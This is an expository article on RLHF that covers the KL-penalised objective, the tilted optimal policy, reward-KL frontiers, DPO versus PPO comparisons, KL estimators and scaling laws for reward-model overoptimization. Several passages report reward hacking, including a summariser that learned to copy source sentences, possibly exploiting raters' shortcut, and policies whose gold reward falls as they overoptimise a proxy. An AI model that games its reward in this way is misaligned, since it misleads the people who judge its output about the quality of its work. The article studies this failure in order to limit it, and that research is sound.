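# The trade-off between reward and KL divergence in RLHF: how it is measured, and alternatives to a fixed KL penalty

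## The training objective and the best trade-off it allows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, though few could define a good summary. RLHF became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and AI companies now use it as one stage of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that process into instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in a usable format; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer.

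RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, which pretraining on raw text doesn't produce. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained only to continue text, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning on good example answers produces a model that stays on the question. This is the *initial model*, π₀, which assigns a probability π₀(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model being trained with RLHF is the *policy*, π(y|x). It begins as a copy of the initial model, and training changes its probabilities.

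A *reward model*, a second network that gives each response a number, r(x,y), drives the shift. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the recipe that later work follows. Its raters picked the best of four continuations of a text, while in most later work they compare two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, in which training adjusts the rewards until the difference between two responses' rewards predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the best policy either.

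Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well.

### Reasons to hold training back

The reward model is a proxy for what people want. It learned from a limited sample of responses, most of them typical of the initial model, and its scores mean little for responses far from that sample. Training until the reward stops rising can therefore lead to *reward hacking*, which is raising the proxy reward without improving, or while worsening, what it stands for.

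Something similar happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise, and it became what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. A charitable reading is that copying is an easy way to stay accurate. But the team also suspected that raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to exploit that shortcut. These runs already included a penalty for drifting from the initial model, so such a penalty can limit this behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

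Maximizing even a perfect reward would make a model's responses less varied. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or on a few if several tie. A milder loss of variety occurs in models trained with automatic checks. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites several studies in which the first answer became more reliable while the chance of finding a correct answer among many attempts fell, sometimes below that of the model before training. Expected reward also doesn't depend on the initial model, so a policy can forget abilities that the reward doesn't measure without lowering its score.

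### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Three algorithms appear often in this literature. Ronald Williams published the first, REINFORCE, in 1992. It samples responses from the policy and raises or lowers the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting a typical reward as a baseline. It follows only the gradient of expected reward.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A separate network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect, so that updates depend on whether results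 are better or worse than expected.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. *OR Else* (2026) treats the group average and the clip as separate design choices and replaces only the clip.

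The clip, which is easy to confuse with the penalty that gives RLHF its trade-off, limits each *update*. It compares the new policy with the latest one, because samples from a policy are a poor guide to very different policies. This makes training much more stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of −0.39 without any limit and 0.82 with the clip at its best setting. But because the comparison is always with the latest policy, the clip doesn't limit the total change over many updates. On one task, they found a KL divergence (a measure of distance between policies, defined below) of about 0.02 between the policies before and after the first update, and hundreds of updates of that size could still add up to a very large change.

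The penalty in RLHF compares the policy with an *anchor*, which in the standard method is the initial model, kept frozen during training. *DeepSeekMath* combines a clip, which discourages large moves away from the latest policy, with a penalty of strength 0.04 for moving away from the anchor. Schulman and colleagues also tested a "KL penalty" with a coefficient β, which did worse than the clip. Their penalty was for moving away from the latest policy, so their β is not equivalent to the β in RLHF papers.

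### The objective

The penalty measures distance with the *KL divergence*, or KL for short. For one prompt it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words, it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the initial model's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A KL of zero means the two models are identical, and any difference makes it positive. A KL of one nat means that the policy gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the initial model gave them, in the geometric average.

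Because of the direction of the comparison, a response that the policy has stopped writing adds nothing to the sum, while a response that the policy favours and the initial model almost never wrote adds a large term. KL therefore penalises the policy heavily for producing new responses but only lightly for losing rare ones. Researchers estimate KL from samples because they cannot sum over every possible text.

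RLHF then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

with both terms averaged over prompts. The *penalty strength* β works as an exchange rate: moving one nat further from the initial model is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than β. Since β has the units of reward per nat, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A β of 0.05 in one paper and 0.05 in another may therefore mean quite different things. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial model's responses. Some papers also use the symbol β for the inverse quantity, so that a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

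Implementations differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO implementations usually subtract β · log(π/π₀) from each response's reward and train on the result, whereas GRPO adds the KL term directly to the loss. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy random enough to continue exploring and to keep it within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because raters judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

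### The best policy for a given penalty

This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. Then

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), so the two terms merge into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) ].

This is almost a KL divergence. The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by Z to get a proper policy:

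π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting this back in gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The term β · log Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β. So π_β is the unique best policy. With the prompt x written explicitly, it is π_β(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Multiplying each of the initial model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaling, gives π_β. Mathematicians call this operation an exponential tilt, and π_β the *tilted policy*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result and a family of related ones from only the fact that KL cannot be negative, and traces the formula's history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists worked with it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.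 Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the initial model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

The formula for π_β is hard to use directly because it includes Z, a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Training can approach π_β without computing Z.

The last line of the derivation also shows that any policy π falls short of the maximum objective value by exactly β · KL(π‖π_β), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret. Two policies can have the same regret for different reasons, one because it gives up reward and the other because it moves further from the reference policy without gaining reward.

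### From one optimum to a frontier

Each possible policy is a point on a graph with KL from the initial model on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. The initial model is at zero KL. The upper boundary of these points is the *ideal frontier*, the highest reward any policy can have at each KL.

The tilted policies trace that whole boundary as β falls from very large to nearly zero. For a fixed β, all policies with the same value of J lie on a straight line of slope β, and a higher J means a higher line. Maximising J means sliding the line up until it touches the cloud at one last point, π_β. No policy lies above this line, so π_β is on the frontier, and the frontier's slope there is β. A large β gives a steep line that touches the cloud close to the initial model. As β shrinks, the line flattens and the point of contact moves to the right.

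One can also fix a limit on KL and maximise reward within it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes this as a convex optimisation problem whose solution is the tilted policy, with its strength set so that the KL just meets the limit. Varying the limit therefore gives the same family of policies, and the same trade-off curve, as varying the penalty.

If 1/β increases by a small amount, the tilted policy's average reward rises by that amount times the variance of the reward under the policy, and its KL rises by the same product divided by β. The slope of reward against KL is therefore β. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a more general formula for when people measure quality by something other than the training reward. It reduces to β when the two are the same.

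Returns diminish along the frontier, with the first nats of KL adding the most reward. This follows from the convexity of KL and doesn't depend on the training algorithm. If a fair coin toss decides which of two policies answers each prompt, the average reward of this mixture is exactly halfway between theirs, while its KL is halfway or less. The frontier therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so its slope never increases as KL grows.

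Very close to the initial model, the gain in reward is roughly σ · √(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the initial model's own responses. This follows from the expansion that Choi and colleagues prove. A slight tilt changes the reward in proportion to the tilt but changes KL in proportion to its square, so the curve starts off vertical, and doubling a small gain takes about four times the KL. If the initial model's responses to a prompt all score about the same, σ is small and reweighting them raises the reward very little.

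Korbak and colleagues mention that Bai and colleagues (2022) saw reward grow roughly linearly with √KL throughout RLHF training, and say that their own Bayesian account doesn't explain this. The expansion makes the pattern less surprising, but it applies only to exact optimisation at small KL, and long training runs optimise approximately and can move beyond small KL.

Published plots show reward and KL averaged over many prompts. The best trade-off between these averages uses the same β on every prompt, but the KL differs from prompt to prompt. The policy moves furthest from the initial model on prompts where that model's responses vary a lot in reward, and hardly moves where the rewards vary little.

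### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The initial model writes A with probability 0.8, B with 0.15 and C with 0.05. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0. B and C are right and earn 1, so the initial model's average reward is 0.2.

Set β to 0.5. The factor e^(r/β) is 1 for A and e², about 7.39, for B and C. Multiplying gives 0.8, 1.108 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 2.278. Dividing by Z gives the tilted policy: 0.351, 0.487 and 0.162. Its average reward is 0.487 + 0.162, or about 0.65. For a tilted policy the KL is the average reward divided by β, minus log Z, which here is 1.298 − 0.823, or about 0.47 nats. Other values of β give these points on the frontier:

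| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.219 | 0.073 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.303 | 0.101 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.699 | 0.233 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the reward by 0.24 and the KL divergence by 0.37 nats, a rate of about 0.67 per nat. Lowering it again to 0.25 raises the reward by another 0.28 and the divergence by 0.79 nats, about 0.36 per nat. Each rate falls between the starting and ending values of β, as it should if β is the slope of reward against KL divergence.

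In every row, B remains three times as likely as C, because the two have equal rewards and the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose instead that a policy never produces C, and writes A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. Its reward is 0.65, the same as the tilted policy's at β = 0.5, but its KL is 0.66 nats instead of 0.47. The extra 0.19 nats comes entirely from changing the balance between two equally good responses. This loss of variety puts the policy below the frontier on the plot, where a KL of 0.66 nats would give a reward of about 0.73.

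Any mixture of B and C earns the full reward of 1, at the top of the curve, so the REINFORCE objective without a penalty doesn't distinguish between them. But keeping B and C at three to one has a KL of log 5, or 1.61 nats, while always writing B has a KL of 1.90 and always writing C has 3.00. Dymetman's note on binary rewards proves that, in general, the policy with the least KL among those that are always right is the initial model with its wrong responses removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. The tilted policies approach this policy as β goes to zero.

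### What real training can reach

Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO runs with the ideal frontier, using a small model of 124 million parameters and a reward they knew exactly, the score of a positive-sentiment classifier. To estimate the optimum, they sampled many continuations from the initial model and reweighted them by e^(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the amount in their main experiments, PPO fell well short of the estimated optimum at the same KL. Longer training largely closed the gap. At larger KL, the estimate would have required too many samples, because the reweighting then depends on continuations that the initial model rarely produces. The experiment covers only one easy task and a small model, but it shows that a run can fall below the frontier just because training stopped early.

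More training may not always reach π_β, because the derivation allowed π to be any distribution, and a neural network with a finite number of weights can represent only some of them. When the network cannot represent π_β, the most training can achieve is the best policy it can represent. Dymetman argues that with a weak penalty this policy tends to be narrow, with most of its probability on a few responses. In his example, three of five responses are right. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and divides its probability among the right responses much as the initial model did. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. By his figures, the narrow policy has the higher J once β falls below about 0.06. The exact optimum would be right more often and keep the variety, but if the network cannot represent it, lowering β favors policies that collapse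 onto a few responses.

The ideal frontier depends on the reward and the initial model, not on the algorithm, the schedule for β or the choice of anchor during training. A policy trained towards a moving anchor still has some reward and some KL from the initial model, so it also lies on or below the same curve. When a new method reports more reward at the same KL, it may have come closer to the frontier than earlier methods, but it cannot have beaten exact optimisation of that reward. This limit applies only to the reward in the formula, which in practice is a proxy. A more trusted measure of quality may behave differently as the policy moves away from the initial model.

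## Drawing the frontier: the DPO sentiment experiment and later comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues could check PPO against the ideal frontier only at small KL, on one easy task. Most later researchers compare methods with each other instead. They train policies with each method, measure each policy's reward and KL, and see which method gets more reward at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues made this a standard test in 2023, when they used it to introduce direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

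### The DPO loss

DPO runs the formula for the tilted policy backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log [ π_β(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two responses' rewards. The standard model of preferences sets the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Putting the policy in training in place of π_β gives a loss for each pair of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

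L = −log σ( β · log [ π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ] − β · log [ π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ] ).

Lowering this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the initial model. The smaller the penalty strength β, the further the policy has to move. To predict a preference with 90% confidence, the two log-ratios must differ by about 2.2/β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.44 nats at β = 5.

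DPO needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, so it is an *offline* method. PPO is *online* because it keeps sampling new responses from the current policy and scoring them.

### The sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Their initial model was GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI language model, which they had fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a review (a token is a word or a piece of one). The true reward was the score from a ready-made sentiment classifier. To make training pairs, they sampled four continuations of each of 25,000 prompts, formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, and marked the continuation with the higher score as preferred. The task is artificial, but it let them plot the true reward, which isn't available for summaries or conversations.

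The experiment had 22 runs, with each method tried at several settings of the parameter that controls how conservative the policy is. For DPO, this was β, set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5. For PPO, it was a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12, and PPO software typically raises or lowers the penalty during training to reach such a target. One version of PPO used a reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO. Two others used the classifier's score directly, one with off-the-shelf settings and one that the team had tuned further. The team measured each policy's average true reward and average KL over whole responses after every 100 training steps until convergence, so the plot includes both partly trained and finished policies.

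DPO had the highest reward at every KL value. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO's trade-off "strictly dominates" PPO's, even when PPO trains on the true reward.

That last comparison is the most informative because PPO was trained on the classifier's score, the same quantity plotted on the vertical axis. Exact optimisation would have put PPO on the ideal frontier, where no policy can get more reward at the same KL. So if DPO's points lie above PPO's, the cause must be PPO's imperfect optimisation rather than a better objective for DPO. If anything, DPO's objective matched the plot less well, because its labels recorded which continuation scored higher but not by how much. The plot includes no estimate of the ideal frontier, so it doesn't show how much reward DPO itself missed.

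The classifier labels a given pair the same way every time, so in principle the DPO loss keeps falling as long as training widens the gap between the two responses. Human labelers disagree about close calls, which limits how far a wider gap can lower the loss. With classifier labels, the KL that a given β leads to therefore depends a good deal on when training stops.

### How the result held up

Several teams soon reran the test with their own methods. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which replaces the KL in DPO with other measures of distance, again found that DPO-style training outperformed PPO on film reviews. It tested PPO at four penalty strengths but DPO only at β = 0.1, which gave PPO more chances to do well but left DPO untested at other strengths. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) kept the task and the interval of 100 steps, and reported a better frontier for its method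 than for DPO. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) used summaries and dialogue instead, and plotted a learned reward against KL. On summaries, DPO had 25% more KL than the new method at the same reward.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) offers a reason why DPO might fall behind. The RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π_β), which mostly penalises a policy for writing responses that the tilted policy π_β would not. The paper proves that DPO, in a generalised form and with enough samples, instead minimises KL(π_β‖π), which penalises a policy for giving too little probability to responses that are likely under π_β. Both are zero when the policy equals π_β, but if the network cannot represent π_β, minimising KL(π_β‖π) favours spreading probability widely, including over poor responses. The paper's own method, EXO, minimises KL(π‖π_β),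 and it beat DPO by a wide margin on the film-review frontier.

The same paper casts doubt on the ranking of DPO over PPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. In the EXO experiments, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the initial model's 77% of the time, against 57% for DPO trained on preference pairs and 70% for DPO trained with a reward model. The percentages are not comparable between the two tests because the models and the comparison summaries differ, but the order of the two methods is reversed.

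In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test that changed only the source of the responses. Both versions used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed size. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on fresh responses from the current policy. A larger preference model, used in place of human judges, compared each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed opponent. On all four datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and a higher peak win rate. This result is more convincing because offline training had more chances to do well: its points came from a sweep over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one group of settings throughout.

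To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on the shuffled set. Offline training hardly improved even with the same examples, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where it came much closer to online training. Training offline on responses from the finished online policies, which were much better than the original data, didn't help much either. Online training seems to do better because its examples match what the policy currently writes. Light shuffling did no harm, so the match can be loose.

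This seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which the offline method won. But PPO differs from DPO in much more than where its responses come from, and it may have been a weak representative of online training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *Back to Basics*. They found that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. A variant called RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, beat both PPO and DPO throughout. They argue that PPO's techniques for reducing noise in its updates suit networks trained from scratch, while a fine-tuned language model starts out good enough not to need them. PPO's clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made little difference. The win rates aren't plotted against KL, so some of the gain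 could come from moving further from the initial model. Still, together with Tang and colleagues' experiments, these results suggest that "DPO dominates PPO" is a finding about the PPO implementations of 2023 on one task.

### Choices behind the plot

Most of these papers report that their own method has the best frontier. This is not very surprising, because drawing a frontier involves many choices.

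Comparisons differ in where their points come from. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), which tested losses that a language model had helped to invent, plotted policies only after convergence, at six values of β from 0.025 to 1. Training at each β aims for the tilted policy for that β, so a converged policy's distance below the ideal frontier reflects what training failed to achieve. The position of a checkpoint from the middle of a run depends on the learning rate and the path training happened to take, so it doesn't correspond to any particular β. Checkpoints take little extra compute, since one run gives dozens of them, but a run that happens to go well improves all of its checkpoints, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Another approach gets a whole curve from one trained model by averaging its weights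 with the initial model's in different proportions.

The horizontal axis can show KL per response or per token. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs between the two models' next-token distributions, so it depends heavily on length. A drift of 0.05 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 60 tokens, the limit in the *Discovering* experiments, and to about 26 nats over 512 tokens, the limit in the EXO experiments. Two plots of "the sentiment experiment" can therefore have quite different horizontal scales. Length can also differ between methods on the same plot. A policy that learns to stop early lowers its KL per response without staying any closer to the initial model on each token. Dividing by length corrects for this, but it hides the extra drift in a policy that learns to write needlessly long responses.

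The vertical axis also varies. The EXO experiments measure sentiment in log odds, which can keep rising after the probability has levelled off near 1. Averages on the two scales can rank the same policies differently, and each scale has its own ideal frontier.

Sampling temperature changes the policy being tested, and a temperature below 1 makes the model's choices more predictable. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO's summaries got much worse at high temperatures while DPO's held up, so a ranking at one temperature may not apply at another. The KL measurement can also go wrong if researchers sample at 0.8 but compute probabilities at 1. The samples then don't come from the policy in the formula, so their average log-ratio is not the KL between the two models.

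The number of runs also affects the frontier, because a frontier keeps only the best points, and more attempts produce better ones by luck alone. If two methods are identical but researchers run one four times as often, that method will on average supply 80% of the points on the joint frontier. The 2023 experiment divided 22 runs among about six methods, which left roughly one run per setting and no way to see how much a repeat would differ.

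KL also doesn't measure compute. Tang and colleagues call KL a budget, but say they did not make compute a main factor in their comparison. Online training has to keep generating and scoring responses, so a team with a fixed number of GPU hours might rank the methods differently.

### Estimating KL from samples

The simplest way to estimate KL is to sample responses from the policy, compute log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) for each, and average the results. This estimate is unbiased, but individual values vary widely and can be negative, even though KL itself is never negative.

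Single-sample estimates of the KL vary widely in the previous section's example with three responses. At β = 0.5 the true KL is 0.47 nats, but a sample of response A gives a log-ratio of −0.82, and a sample of B or C gives 1.18. The standard deviation is 0.95, twice the true KL. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1.

In 2020 John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, popularised a correction that adds π₀(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero over the policy's responses, so the estimate stays right on average, and no corrected value can be negative. In the example, A now gives 0.45 and B or C gives 0.49, and the standard deviation falls from 0.95 to about 0.015.

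The correction works badly once the policy almost never writes something that the initial model often wrote. At β = 0.1 the policy writes A about once in 5,500 responses, while the initial model wrote it 80% of the time. A sample of B or C now gives 0.81, and a sample of A gives about 4,400. The average over very many samples is still the true 1.61, but a few hundred samples will usually include no A and so give 0.81, about half the true value. The plain log-ratio would give 1.61 almost every time.

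Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in practice and proposed an estimator without it. They still sample responses, but at each position they compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, over the whole vocabulary, and add up the results. The choice of response is still random, but the calculation at each position adds no further randomness. The estimate is right on average, never negative, and never more variable than the plain log-ratio. It also adds little computation, because generating a token already involves computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

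They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each. The table gives the average estimate in nats and its standard deviation.

| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
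| Schulman's correction, multiplied by the best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Amini and colleagues trace the instability of Schulman's correction to negative reviews, which the initial model readily writes but the trained policy almost never does. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical error, though a sample that misses rare responses could also lower it, as in the example.

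Judging by the table, the plain log-ratio is probably accurate enough for drawing a frontier. Even with one sample per prompt, its error is 0.16 on 6.76, or about 2%. Tang and colleagues used one sample on each of 256 prompts, which would raise the error to about 0.23 for this model, not counting variation from the choice of prompts. Errors of that size won't hide a clear gap between two methods. The better estimator halves the variance, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. It may matter more inside the training loss, where a noisy KL affects every update.

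### A hook and a near tie

Two later plots show how much a frontier depends on where its points come from. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) give PPO more detailed feedback. Ordinary RLHF scores a response once, at the end, so PPO has to work out which tokens earned the score. Their method, attention-based credit, divides the score among the tokens according to how much weight the reward model gave each one when scoring the response. They prove that a policy that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. The method can therefore help training get closer to the best policy, or reach it sooner, but it doesn't make a better policy possible.

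Researchers compared a new method with ordinary RLHF by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They did ten runs per method, with the same KL target for each, and plotted average reward against average KL as training went on. The new method had higher reward at almost every KL, and it matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps.

During ordinary RLHF, KL rose above its final level, then fell as training converged. The curve therefore passes through the same KL twice, first with a half-trained policy and later with a better one. Treating the part where KL is rising as the frontier underrates ordinary RLHF. Chan and colleagues also point out that a rule that stops training when KL crosses a limit may trigger during the overshoot, before training reaches the better policy.

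Chan and colleagues' experiments with longer reviews show another way in which averages mislead. Ordinary RLHF's average reward dropped as the required length grew to 140–160 tokens because more runs failed outright. The successful runs generally did as well as those on shorter reviews. The new method's greater reliability is valuable in itself, but a team that does several runs and keeps the best one would see a much smaller difference than the averages suggest. Chan and colleagues also say that they didn't search extensively for settings that might have prevented these failures.

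Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, instead plotted the reward and KL of each run's final policy, measured on held-out prompts. Their method, KLQ, trains the model to predict the future reward, minus the KL penalty, that follows from each possible next token. It then computes the policy from those predictions with the same exponential formula as the tilted policy. They trained billion-parameter models to summarise posts and answer in dialogues, varying the penalty strength between runs. KLQ took almost exactly as long to train as PPO.

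The two curves nearly coincided, and Brown and colleagues attribute most of the remaining differences to noise. Their evidence is that the curves sometimes fall as KL grows, even after smoothing. The ideal frontier for the training reward never falls, so a dip means that some runs optimised worse than others. The similarity also has some theoretical support, since the paper proves that KLQ's updates match those of a modified PPO.

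An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength. KLQ may improve something that the reward model doesn't measure. But the comparison used just 32 prompts per dataset and reused them at every strength, so the consistent preference is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When one method dominates another

Method A dominates method B if, for every policy B produces, A produces one with at least as much reward and no more KL. This is easy to check on a set of plotted points but harder to show for the methods themselves.

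Both methods need the same initial model, the same reward on the vertical axis, and the same prompts, length limit, temperature and definition of KL. They also need similar tuning effort and a stated amount of compute. If the sweeps are unequal, the losing method should get the larger one, as it did in Tang and colleagues' comparison. The result applies only to the range of KL that both methods reached, so if one method stays below 5 nats, the comparison doesn't show how the two differ at 20 nats.

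Each method's frontier should also include the straight lines between its points, because choosing at random between two trained policies does at least that well. A dip between two good points therefore shouldn't count against a method. Including the lines also prevents a method from looking better only because the other method's sweep had a gap.

The gap should be larger than the difference between repeated runs of one method, and ideally it should also hold on prompts that weren't used to choose the best policies. To test whether their result was luck, Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with their estimator in the loss and 18 with the plain one, across the same range of penalty strengths, and pooled all 36. The models trained with their estimator made up 76% of the points on the joint frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats. With equal numbers of models, chance would give about half.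 They then shuffled the labels repeatedly to see how often chance would produce a split that uneven, and found both results statistically significant.

A gap that passes all these tests may still close with more training, as the gap between Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs and the ideal frontier largely did. If the slower method's reward at a fixed KL is still rising when the runs end, the plot is evidence that the other method learns faster, but only longer runs can show whether it also reaches a higher reward at that KL.

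## When the reward is only a proxy: the gold reward experiments

In the film-review experiments, the reward was the quantity the researchers cared about, whereas in ordinary RLHF it is only a proxy. Stiennon and colleagues checked a reward model against human judges in 2020. As their summarisation policies moved further from the initial model, people at first preferred the summaries more often and then less often, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. But human comparisons are expensive, and tracing whole curves for many reward models requires a lot of them.

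Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project instead. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised policies against each proxy and measured the gold reward of the results, on a scale where the initial model averages 0 and the gold scores have variance 1.

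They optimised against the proxy with PPO and with *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. In best-of-n, the initial model writes n responses and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 described a tornado, and its proxy score was higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23) but its gold score was lower (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a higher gold score than the sponge. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

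### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write the curves in terms of d = √KL, following Bai and colleagues. Their coefficients are α and β, renamed a and c here because β already stands for the penalty strength. The gold reward is

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − c·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (a − c·log d)

with separately fitted values of a and c for each method. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises early on, and c how quickly further optimisation eats into the gain. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. The team chose it using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula is on weaker ground. Its slope in d is infinite at zero, which not even exact optimisation could achieve, and the team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

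Setting the derivative of the RL curve to zero gives a peak at log d = a/c − 1, where the gold reward is c·d. With the invented values a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 1.5, so d is 4.48, the KL is about 20 nats and the gold reward is 0.90. By 148 nats the gold reward has fallen back to zero, the initial model's level. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so a team that knows roughly where the peak is doesn't need to hit it exactly. For any a and c, the formula implies that stopping at half the best KL loses about 5% of the peak gain, and going to twice the best KL loses about 8%.

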